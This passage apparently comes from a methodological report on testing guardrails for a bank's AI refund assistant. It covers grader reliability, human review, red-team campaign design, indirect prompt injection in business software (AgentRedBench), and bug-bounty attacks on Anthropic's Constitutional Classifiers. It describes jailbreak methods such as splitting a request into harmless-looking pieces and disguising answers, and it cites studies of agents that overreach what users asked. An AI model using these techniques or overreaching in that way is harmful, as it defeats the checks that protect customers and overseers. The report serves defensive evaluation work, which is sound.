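Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same verdict. When failures are rare it is almost always high, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would produce.

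Suppose two graders each call 10% of the bank's outputs harmful and agree on 90%. By chance, both would call an output harmful 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and harmless 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Of 1,000 outputs, the two graders flag 100 each, but only 50 are flagged by both. Each grader therefore passes half of the outputs that the other flags as failures.

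Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every label is the same. If two people each call 79 of 80 answers harmful but disagree about which one is harmless, they agree on 78 of the 80, yet kappa is slightly below zero. For this reason, Gao reported only the raw agreement, 75 out of 80, for a check in which two people labelled 80 answers, nearly all harmful. A grader with a moderate kappa may still be unusable. Llama-3.1-8B had a kappa of 0.45 on the set where it found no successful attacks. The bank should report raw agreement, kappa and the number of outputs in each category.

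### One grader, checked four ways

In their tests of guardrail stacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed used an LLM to score each answer against a rubric, at the setting that should make its output vary least. They compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls and found that the score differed in 17.6% of them and the verdict in 4.7%. To reduce this noise, they graded each answer five times and took the majority.

They also compared it with a second grader. On Vicuna, their main target, raw agreement ranged from 78% to 87% across three runs, and kappa from 0.33 to 0.59. On Llama 2, raw agreement was higher, at 90% to 93%, but kappa was still only 0.43 to 0.52. Llama 2 refused almost everything, so the graders had many easy answers to agree on.

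The grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly when the attack had worked. The main attack produced 197 of the 240, and the second grader judged 152 of those successful. Recording every refusal to grade as "no harm found" would have lowered the main attack's success rate by 7 to 9 points for every safeguard except the guard model, which had blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. The bank should count ungraded answers separately and send them to another grader or a person.

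One author labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts or which safeguard was in place. The sample was deliberately hard, with 341 answers on which the grader's five votes had split, the 197 ungraded answers from the main attack and only 80 answers on which all five votes agreed. The author found 494 successful attacks. The automated labels included 342 of these, a recall of 0.69, and had a precision of 0.85. On the answers with split votes, the author and the grader agreed about as often as they would by chance.

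The annotator also disagreed with 17 of the 80 unanimous verdicts. A grader can evidently make the same mistake five times in a row, so a bank that reviews only disputed verdicts will miss some of its grader's errors.

The grader's recall of 0.69 doesn't apply to ordinary answers, which are easier to grade. When Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced the grader's labels with the annotator's, no safeguard's attack success rate rose by more than six points.

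With only one annotator, nobody can tell whether a disagreement with the grader is the grader's mistake or the annotator's unusual reading of the rubric. The annotator later relabelled 124 answers and gave 93% of them the same label, but someone who misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it again. An annotator who is also an author is likely to share the study's assumptions about what counts as a successful attack.

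### Setting up a review

People do three separate jobs for the bank's assistant: they label test results, attack the system and approve live actions. Their labels are the standard for checking the automated graders. The bank can also give people time for labelling more easily than for the other two jobs, since no customer is waiting for the answer.

The labellers need a written rubric that settles awkward cases in advance. In Bin Safi's study, some answers explained how to protect card data when the request was for ways to steal it. Counting these answers as evasions instead of refusals, a decision made after labelling, raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 points. Together with two other late decisions, it raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, with the same answers and grader. For the bank, one awkward case is the £5,000 refund request that the cap blocks. IMDA recommends simple scales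 because people apply complicated ones inconsistently, so "pass", "fail" and "can't tell" may be enough.

Two people then label each answer independently, without seeing the grader's verdict. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of people agreed on 85% of one small sample and 79% of another, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.70. If the bank hires outside labellers, it can test them first. Schwinn and colleagues required their labellers to pass a ten-example quiz, then reviewed 90 of the labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

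A third person settles the disagreements and adds the reasoning to the rubric. In Gao's check, all five disputed answers turned out to be harmful. In two of them, a polite refusal at the start had misled the annotator who called the answer harmless.

The bank can't label everything, so it has to choose a sample. Suppose it has 2,000 test outputs and its grader votes five times on each. It calls 60 failures unanimously and 1,800 passes unanimously, and the other 140 are split or ungraded. The bank's labellers read the 60 and the 140, plus a random 200 of the 1,800 passes:

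| Grader's verdict | Outputs | Labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous failure | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Split or ungraded | 140 | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Unanimous pass | 1,800 | 200 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 124 | 156 |

The estimated failure rate is 156 out of 2,000, or 7.8%. If the bank had reviewed only the disputed outputs and trusted the rest, it would have reported 130 failures, or 6.5%. The estimate of 36 failures among the 1,800 passes is rough, because four failures in a sample of 200 are consistent with anything from about 10 to 90 in all 1,800. A larger sample of passes would narrow that range.

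Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. IMDA advises setting this pass mark before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results, and giving a reason for any later change. It recommends allowing no known failures for outputs linked to severe or irreversible harm. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. That might suit questions about opening hours, but the bank wouldn't accept improper payments in 5% of its refund tests. Its fraud and complaints specialists should set the pass marks because they know the consequences of each kind of failure.

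The pass mark should apply to the corrected rate. Suppose the limit is 4% and the grader reports a failure rate of 3.5%. If a random sample shows that the grader has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69, the corrected rate is 4.3%, and the assistant fails.

### Approving live refunds

Staff who approve refunds have less time than labellers and see far more routine cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve as approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of permission prompts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

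A test with dangerous commands is more informative. The software blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making automated review the default.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no advantage for automated review over human approval. People without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action let through 40% of the excessive ones, and an automated reviewer let through about 46%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts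 from 18 to 11. That group let through about 60%, mostly by approving the actions when asked. Fewer prompts did not guarantee more careful decisions, but the study can't show why because the three designs differed in several ways.

Reviewers also need an approval prompt that shows them enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. The bank's reviewers should therefore see the amount, the matching fee and the customer's earlier refunds instead of a raw tool call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a reviewer can't distinguish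 the twentieth improper refund of £95 from the first unless the screen also shows the other nineteen.

The bank can measure its reviewers' attention by planting refund requests that they should reject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this method, along with rotating staff between tasks. If reviewers catch 36 of 40 planted requests in the morning and 22 of 40 in the late afternoon, the bank should shorten their shifts or send them fewer cases. It shouldn't use their approvals as labels for its graders. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. A grader tuned to match such approvals would learn to pass the improper refunds that tired reviewers let through.

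## Red-teaming the assembled system

Once the bank knows how often its graders are wrong, it can attack the whole assistant and count how many attacks succeed. IMDA distinguishes two kinds of red teaming. Content red teaming looks for unacceptable text in the assistant's answers. Cybersecurity red teaming looks for classic security failures, such as tampering and loss of service, across the fuller software stack, including servers, accounts and the connections between systems.

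A content team testing the bank's assistant might get the model to coach a customer in making a false hardship claim, or to promise compensation that the policy doesn't offer. A full-stack team might find that the refund tool accepts any account number, so a customer can redirect someone else's refund to herself. It might also find that suppliers can add pages to the policy library without approval, or that a flood of messages makes the refund check time out. The assistant's answers could be polite and accurate in all three of these cases, so a content grader would pass every transcript.

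IMDA's guidelines deal only with content red teaming. An assistant that can pay out money needs security red teaming as well, and the two teams should share their findings. A security engineer may see the open policy library as a minor permissions fault until a content tester points out that an attacker could plant an instruction there, which the model would read while serving an honest customer.

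Red teamers can also act as ordinary or confused users rather than attackers, and IMDA includes such testers. In late 2024 it brought together experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries to test LLMs in their own languages, and they found cultural bias in everyday use as well as under attack. At the bank, a customer who describes the same fee twice in one rambling message might accidentally get two refunds.

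### Testing what customers will use

Like the tests after an update, a red-team campaign has to run on the exact configuration that the bank will release, including its thresholds and streaming settings. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe several generations of classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons. During development and red teaming, they found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks. They warn that a configuration error can defeat even a perfect classifier, and tests of the classifier alone would not reveal such an error.

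Testers should also attack the assistant through the chat window that customers use. If they call the model directly, they skip the login, the input filter and the refund cap, and many of the attacks they report would fail against the real assistant. They would also miss attacks that depend on the interface, such as those using an uploaded document or a conversation from last week that the assistant resumes from memory.

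The bank can't hand out real money during a test, so it needs a copy of the system with invented customers and a dummy payment service. The copy must enforce the same caps and daily limits as the real system. If customers can send 30 messages an hour and the bank lifts that limit for its testers, the campaign measures what an attacker could do with more access than any customer has.

### A campaign against the refund assistant

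The bank begins by identifying its assets and likely attackers. Its assets are customers' money, customers' data and the service itself. The attackers include a customer who wants a refund she isn't owed, a fraud ring with 200 stolen logins, and a supplier who sends documents to the policy library. Because they have different access, the bank runs a separate test for each, with its own budget. IMDA matches the testers to the aim of the test. A search for specific harms needs people who know the subject, such as the bank's fraud investigators, while an open-ended search for blind spots may need a mix of specialists, technical attackers and ordinary users.

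Next, the bank writes down the forbidden outcomes in terms that a grader can check, such as "A payment leaves the bank that matches no fee charged to that customer" rather than "The assistant behaves irresponsibly", which is too vague. A careless list can make good behaviour count as failure. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* shows how a company can add its own categories of harm to a scan, and one sample category for a bank covers customers who report suspicious transactions. An assistant that helped those customers would probably get a higher attack success rate.

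The next step is to run the same set of perhaps 300 attack prompts and 300 harmless ones against every release. This catches easily found failures before expensive human testers start work, and lets the bank compare one version with the next.

After that, people and software attack adaptively, using the assistant's replies to plan the next attempt. If a request fails because it names no fee, the tester can name one next time. IMDA notes that red teaming can follow a conversation over many turns, which benchmarks handle badly. It lists the number of turns before an unsafe answer as a common measure. The bank should set the number of attempts in advance, for example 20 for each of 50 improper refunds, because a team that continues until something breaks can't report a meaningful success rate.

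The graders mark every attempt, including those that look like obvious refusals. The testers then need to reproduce the successful attacks, because some succeed by chance. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of paying out on any attempt, whatever the wording. A thousand attempts will produce about ten payouts, and the testers may credit the wording for each one. If they repeat each of those ten wordings 20 times, starting a fresh session each time, they will get about two payouts in 200 tries and learn that the wording made no difference. A wording that gets a payout in 12 of 20 tries has exposed a real weakness, and the testers can see in the trace which checks missed it.

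To rate severity, IMDA suggests considering how much is at stake in the field, who suffers, whether the application faces the public and which other systems it connects to. The bank's findings might look like this:

| Finding | Worked on repetition | Worst result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of a fee that the bank never charged | 3 of 20 | £95 a time, up to the daily limit | High |
| Another customer's address in a reply | 1 of 20 | A disclosure that the bank can't undo | High |
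| Coaching in a false hardship claim | 12 of 20 | False claims that staff may catch | Medium |
| Request for a £5,000 refund | 20 of 20 | None while the payment cap works | Low |

The attack that succeeds most often is the least urgent to fix here, so a single average success rate would be a poor guide to what the bank should do first.

After each fix, the testers rerun the original attack, some variations on it and the whole fixed set of prompts, including the harmless ones. The adaptive attackers also get a new budget, because their earlier attempts targeted the defence as it was before the fix, and a fix that stops one wording of an attack may not stop another.

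### Scanners, with guardrails and without

Software such as garak can run much of this campaign. Garak's probes send the attacks and its separate detectors score the replies, so the bank can replace a weak detector without rewriting the attacks. A clean report may mean that the defence is strong or that the detector can't recognise a failure. For example, a detector that reads only replies would miss a refund that the assistant paid without mentioning it, so the bank would have to add one that reads the payment records.

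Red Hat builds its red-teaming workflow on the scanner garak and offers it as a preview, which it doesn't recommend for production. One LLM writes test prompts for each category of harm, the scanner sends each prompt to the target unchanged, and a judge model decides whether the target complied. If the target refused, the scanner tries stronger methods: a hostile replacement for the system prompt, variations on that replacement, a translation, and finally an attacker LLM that rewrites the prompt in response to the target's replies. Once a method works on a prompt, the scanner doesn't try the remaining methods on it.

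For an ablation test of its guardrails, the bank would run the scan with and without them. It should compare the overall success rates, because the rates for individual methods can mislead. Suppose 400 of 1,000 prompts succeed unchanged against the bare model, which leaves 600 to try in translation, the only other method in this example. With guardrails, only 50 succeed unchanged, which leaves 950. If 60 translated prompts succeed in each run, translation's success rate falls from 10% to about 6%, even though the guardrails may not have helped against translation. Both runs should also use the same prompts, since differences between freshly written prompts could hide or exaggerate the guardrails' effect.

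If the target returns an error code, the scanner records a refusal without consulting the judge, so a guardrail service that crashed and returned nothing but errors would get a perfect score. Red Hat describes the scan as testing the full stack as users would experience it, but a bank customer can't replace the system prompt. Results from the method that does so apply to an attacker who has already got inside the bank's systems.

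An early comparison of this kind suggests that more guardrails don't always help. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports garak scans of a sample chatbot built on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a long-outdated model. Without protection, the chatbot resisted 50% of attempts to make it write malware. Instructions in the prompt raised this to 92%, dialogue rails to 94%, and checks on input and output to 100%. Against a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, the same four set-ups resisted 27%, 41%, 61% and 53% of attempts. NVIDIA gives no margin of error, so the drop after the last layer was added may be chance. It also didn't test whether the guardrails blocked legitimate requests.

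### Reading an attack success rate

Suppose the bank reports an attack success rate of 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same calculation as for a grader's false alarms. A fraud ring with 200 stolen logins could make that many attempts in a morning. But the 1% might mean that one improper refund in 100 can be obtained every time and the other 99 never can. Repeating a failed attempt then doesn't help, but anyone who finds the one that works can use it until the bank notices. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts were allowed and what was counted.

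Testers who have read the system prompt and can see which check blocked each message will usually get further than testers who see only the chat window. Failed attacks by the informed testers are therefore stronger evidence of safety, but if one succeeds, the bank still has to ask whether a customer could have learned what the testers knew.

Red-team results should include the false-block rate alongside the attack success rate, because any assistant can resist attacks by refusing every request. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack stopped nearly all attempts at their main attack but also refused most of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

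A usable result for the bank might read as follows. Testers who knew the refund policy but not the system prompt requested 50 improper refunds through the chat window, trying each one up to 20 times. The system paid six of the 50 at least once. In the same week, the same version wrongly refused 24 of 2,000 honest requests.

Finding no failures in random samples can't replace such a test, because the 3/n bound covers only requests like those in the sample. Sampling from a library of attacks would help only a little, since the bound would then cover only attacks drawn from that library in the same proportions.

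An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to choose his next attempt. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the bank's checks. Someone guessing at random would need about 10,000 tries on average. An attacker who could rule out half of the remaining wordings after each refusal would need about 14. Real refusals reveal less than that, but they do reveal something. FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pipeline that stopped every earlier attack but failed 71% of the time against one designed for it.

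When an adaptive campaign finds nothing, the bank can say that these testers, with this access and budget, did not succeed. No standard formula converts that result into a failure rate for other attackers.

### Two public chatbots in Singapore

The testing company AIDX tested a health chatbot belonging to Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency. It used about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts covering 14 attack methods. If AIDX divided the prompts evenly, each method got 50, too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent, even against an attacker who doesn't adapt. A test like this is useful for identifying which attack methods to examine further.

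Changi Airport's customer-service chatbot went through a more adaptive test. According to IMDA, the airport and the testing company Prism Eval first agreed on six categories of unwanted behaviour, including misinformation and social engineering. Prism Eval's software then wrote adversarial prompts, had an LLM judge score the chatbot's replies and used the scores to improve the next prompts. This method can find unusual cases that nobody would write by hand. But it also misses failures the judge doesn't recognise, because the search moves towards whatever the judge scores highly. IMDA gives no success rate and recommends adding attack methods more specific to the airport's situation.

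### Planted instructions in business software

Neither of those tests focused on indirect prompt injection, in which text planted in one system can influence what an agent does in another. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested this with 215 scenarios in simulated versions of 24 business products, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each scenario, an honest user makes an ordinary request, and the attacker controls only some of the text that the agent reads while carrying it out.

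An attacker LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote new planted text for every run. It had the user's request, the format of the product's data, and up to five attempts. After each failure, it received a judge's written explanation of why the text had failed, an advantage that a supplier who plants a sentence in a document wouldn't normally have.

The attacks exploited vague requests. If the user asked the agent to send a message without naming the recipient, planted text could supply one. Other attacks changed the content of a message or put the attacker's link into the agent's answer. Two further types, which tried to make the agent change extra fields or use an extra tool, worked at most 2% of the time on every model. In those scenarios the user had set an explicit limit, such as permission to update only one field. The bank could set similar limits in its own tasks, such as telling the agent to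 refund one named fee and do nothing else, but it would have to test whether they hold when money is involved.

Without a guardrail, attacks succeeded at least partly in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models. The rates were 64% to 73% for three OpenAI models, 79% to 81% for three Google models and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates are higher than a random set of scenarios would produce, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack had already worked, at least partly, on Claude Haiku 4.5. They acknowledge this and ask readers to rely on the ranking of the models instead. But the selection also affects the ranking, because only Haiku was already known to be vulnerable in every scenario. The 47-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet is therefore doubtful evidence for their view that safety training explains most of the difference.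 The two models also differ in size and general ability.

The number of attempts changes the picture considerably. Eight models and 215 scenarios make 1,720 pairings, and the attacker succeeded in 1,017 of them within five attempts, or 59%. About 65% of those successes came on the first attempt, so a test that allowed only one would have reported about 38%. (These counts seem to leave out partial successes, which the rates for each model include.)

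Dingeto and Leeney also tried to separate the benefit of adapting from that of trying again. On 96 scenarios, making several tries raised the success rate by 13.6 points over a single try, and using the judge's feedback added another 8.3 points. The 95% interval for the gain from feedback runs from −4 to +21 points, so the feedback may have contributed nothing.

They then trained a small guard model on attacks from the benchmark and placed it between the tools and the agent. On scenarios where an attack had succeeded before, it cut the success rate from about 87% to about 11% for three target models. In detection tests it flagged none of 110 realistic harmless texts, which is compatible with a false-block rate of up to 2.7%. Four existing guard models each caught under 10% of the attacks in the same material, probably because their developers had trained them on other kinds of text.

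Dingeto and Leeney measured the drop to 11% by replaying the same planted texts with the guard switched on. Nobody rewrote the texts to get past the guard, so the result doesn't show how well it would stop an adaptive attacker. When other LLMs wrote new attacks, without aiming at the guard, its recall fell from 99% to between 86% and 90%. If the bank bought such a guard, it would have to run the attacker again with the guard in place.

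### Paying people to break Anthropic's classifiers

The longest published campaigns by human attackers targeted Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These are guard models trained on synthetic examples that an LLM generates from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is acceptable. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, attack strategies that work across most of the dangerous questions in a field.

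The first campaign tested a prototype around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic counted 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months and could earn up to $15,000, according to MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*. To succeed, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that nobody did. Under this strict definition of success, a participant who got nine answers would have failed.

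The prototype was also too cautious for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but Anthropic checked that version's resistance with synthetic tests. A buyer who combined the 3,000 hours of red-teaming with the 0.38 points would overstate the evidence, because the two figures come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported 23.7% extra computation and one universal jailbreak, found by a bug bounty participant.

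The 2025 design checked the user's message with one classifier and the model's answer with another. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get around it by breaking a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Still, the difference between the two suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

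The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. They then reduced the compute it needed in two steps. First, they built a cascade from a small classifier and a larger one. In the final design, a probe that reads the main model's internal activity screens the traffic with almost no extra compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined their scores. The probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank attacks than two separate classifiers did, so each could correct more of the other's mistakes. The bank could copy this design only if it ran its own model, because customers of a hosted model don't normally have access to its internal activity.

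Paid red-teamers attacked each version. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production queries refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
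| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Participants spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final version, for rewards of up to $35,000. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

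The reduction in computation is beyond doubt, but the evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and would have produced one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final version shows no clear improvement in protection over the two middle versions. Anthropic also changed the campaigns before testing the last two versions, replacing half of the questions, changing the rewards and beginning to give participants sample questions with marking criteria.

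Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, and both middle versions refused less than the final one. All these rates include correct refusals, so the system turned away an even smaller share of honest users.

The rate of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries measures how rarely people discovered a new method. It should not be read as an attack success rate of 0.0005%, because someone who has a working method can use it again and tell others.

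These results don't transfer easily to the bank. Ordinary users rarely ask about making weapons, so a classifier can be strict about that subject and annoy few people. But a fraudulent refund request looks much like an honest one, so a strict classifier would also block honest customers.

### What people and software find

Participants in the paid programme that tested the exchange classifiers made 569,000 queries but found no universal jailbreak for the version with a small and a large classifier. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bank that had looked only at the programme's result would have thought the system safer than it was. The comparison shows that the strongest attackers are likely to combine skill with automated tools. It can't show how much the automation contributed, because the experts differed from the participants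 in skill as well as in tools.

Software is good at varying attacks. In a pilot for AgentRedBench, Dingeto and Leeney looked at 15 scenarios in which the first attempt had failed. In 60% of them, the attacker LLM then tried a substantially different approach, such as a new cover story. In 27%, it only reworded the old text, because the agent had never used the tool that the attack needed and no wording could change that. In the remaining 13%, the agent hadn't read the planted text at all. The researchers don't claim that their attacker discovers new categories of attack.

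A person in the same position can ask why the agent never opened the document and look for another way to reach it. People can also recognise harms that the test's designers didn't list, and they notice when the fault lies in the software around the model. But their results depend heavily on how the organiser instructs and pays them. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and marking criteria improved the submissions, and they changed the payments so that an attack answering more questions earned more. If the bank paid its testers for each improper refund, it would probably receive many versions of one trick and few reports of leaked addresses. IMDA adds that the work can expose people to distressing material, so the organiser may need to limit their hours.

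Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red teaming alongside automated tests, because developers who rely on synthetic benchmarks alone may fit their defences to a limited set of cases. At the bank, a fraud investigator might discover a new attack by noticing that the assistant trusts any message quoting a complaint number. The automated attacker can then try a thousand versions of that attack overnight and measure how often they succeed.

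## Measuring guardrails on live traffic

In a red-team campaign, the bank knows which requests are attacks because its own testers wrote them. Once the assistant is live, requests arrive without labels. The bank can count the requests its guardrails blocked, but it has to estimate how many of those were harmful and how many harmful requests got through.

### The trace of a blocked refund

Suppose a customer asks for one of two identical £35 fees back, and the check on the refund tool stops the payment. The trace might look like this:

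| Step | Version | What the trace holds | Score / threshold | Decision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 4.2 | Customer's message | 0.31 / 0.80 | Pass | 40 ms |
| Retriever | Index of 2 June | Page on duplicate fees | – | Return one page | 120 ms |
| Model | Same model requested and used | Draft reply, call to refund £35 | – | Propose refund | 1,900 ms |
| Tool check | 2.1 | Refund call, customer's fee records | 0.83 / 0.80 | Block, send to staff | 310 ms |
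| Final outcome | – | Reviewer's note that both fees exist | – | Pay refund | 19 hours |

A dashboard that counts blocks would show this as a stopped fraud, but the final outcome shows that the block was a mistake. That field is the most useful one. It is also the hardest to fill in, because the outcome comes from another system the next day and the bank has to match it to the right trace.

The other fields help explain the mistake. A score of 0.83 is barely above the threshold, whereas 0.99 would suggest that the check was completely wrong about the request. The retrieved text shows that the model worked from the right page. The version numbers let an analyst compare this trace with others. If most blocks with scores this close to the threshold began with version 2.1 of the tool check, the update probably caused them. The delays show how long the customer waited for each step and how close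 each check came to timing out.

Not every product records all of this. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* lists what NeMo Guardrails can log for each request, rail that ran, action within a rail and model call. The fields for a rail include its name and whether it stopped the request, but no score or threshold, so the bank would have to add them. OpenTelemetry, the open standard that NVIDIA follows, has fields for an evaluation's score and label. NeMo Guardrails' newer engine also silently discards traces if the developer turns tracing on but doesn't set up the software that receives them.

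The text fields pose the greatest privacy risk. The customer's message may mention her health or her debts, and the fee records show her finances. Even a score of 0.83 beside her customer number records that the bank suspected her of fraud. NVIDIA's newer engine stores the input text and the reason for a block only if the developer turns on content capture. Anulum's *OpenTelemetry Eval Trace Standard*, the documentation of a small guardrail project, describes a trace with only identifiers, counts, scores and labels. An analyst could tell from such a trace that version 2.1 blocks more refunds than version 2.0, but not whether the customers deserved those refunds.

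As a compromise, the bank could keep the full text of blocked requests and a random 1% of the rest for 30 days, and keep scores and versions for a year. It needs some text from requests that passed because those include any the guardrails should have blocked.

### From blocked requests to harmful ones

The share of requests that a guardrail flags includes the harmful requests it caught and the harmless ones it blocked by mistake:

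flagged share = recall × harmful share + false-block rate × (1 − harmful share).

Solving for the harmful share gives

harmful share = (flagged share − false-block rate) / (recall − false-block rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to automated graders and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

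Suppose the bank's filter blocks 1.2% of requests, with a false-block rate of 1% and a recall of 95%. The estimated harmful share is 0.002 / 0.94, or 0.21%. In a million requests, the filter blocks 12,000, of which only about 2,000 are harmful, and misses about 106 harmful ones.

If the true false-block rate is 1.2% instead of 1%, the estimate falls to zero, and honest customers account for all 12,000 blocks. At 1.3% it becomes negative, which is impossible for a share. The bank therefore needs to measure the false-block rate very precisely. If the filter blocked 20 of 2,000 harmless test messages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%, and the harmful share anywhere from zero to about 0.6%. Measuring the false-block rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 harmless messages. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which applies the same correction to police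 crash reports, warns that when about one case in a thousand is real, the corrected count is meaningless unless there are almost no false positives.

Unlike the earlier correction for graders, which used precision, this formula works for traffic with any share of harmful requests. But it assumes that recall and the false-block rate are the same on live traffic as in the test. If fraudsters have found wordings that cut recall to 50%, the same 1.2% implies a harmful share of 0.41%, almost twice the first estimate.

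When a check flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied generated conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100, the agent's automatic quality gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The gate raised no alarms mainly because the LLM judge's notes could not affect it. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. A bank could make the same mistake by logging a guard model's scores without connecting them to the software that blocks requests. Its traces would then contain high scores next to the decision "pass".

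### Finding the harm that got through

Reading random samples of passed traffic is the most direct way to look for misses, but misses are rare. In the example above, there are 106 among 988,000 passed requests, or about one in 9,300. The bank would have to read about 28,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding even one. A smaller sample can still put an upper limit on the number of misses, but even if 3,000 random messages contained no harm, that limit would be almost 1,000.

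The bank can find more misses by sampling heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 5,000 of the passed requests scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The bank reads 500 of them and finds ten frauds, which implies about 100 in the group. It also reads 500 of the other 983,000 passed requests and finds none, but there could still be up to 5,900 frauds among them. That second group matters because a guard model is often confident when it is wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) found that scores alone were a poor guide to missed harm because many misses had confident "safe" verdicts.

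Reviewers should read whole conversations. Zhang, Wang and Lei found that the automated checks were better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language, than faults that depended on earlier turns. In one of their tests, a customer asks what is in her cart, says she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who reads only the agent's confirmation would miss the problem.

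Complaints reveal some of the problems that samples miss. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail sold by the security company Sangfor, whose staff learned of new categories of harm mainly from customers. One was a bank whose traffic contained requests for help with gambling that the guardrail had let through. But complaints about a bank's refund assistant are biased towards refunds refused to honest customers, because fraudsters don't report being overpaid.

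A second, slower check can run overnight on traffic that the first check allowed, when nobody is waiting for a reply. It should work differently from the first, since similar checks tend to miss the same cases. Sangfor's system looks for unfamiliar subjects by measuring how far each conversation is from its ten nearest neighbours in the guardrail's training data. It keeps the most unusual conversations, groups similar ones and sends any group of at least 30 conversations to staff, who decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change or noise. The system would therefore not alert staff to a fraud that only a dozen customers had tried.

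*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a second check, based on what jailbreaks do. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question it came with, attaches the jailbreak to other questions known to be harmful, and tests whether a model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. It was worse overall than a regularly retrained ordinary detector, but it found some new types of attack that the detector had missed. A 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, so the bank would have to use the check to suggest cases for analysts, not to block customers.

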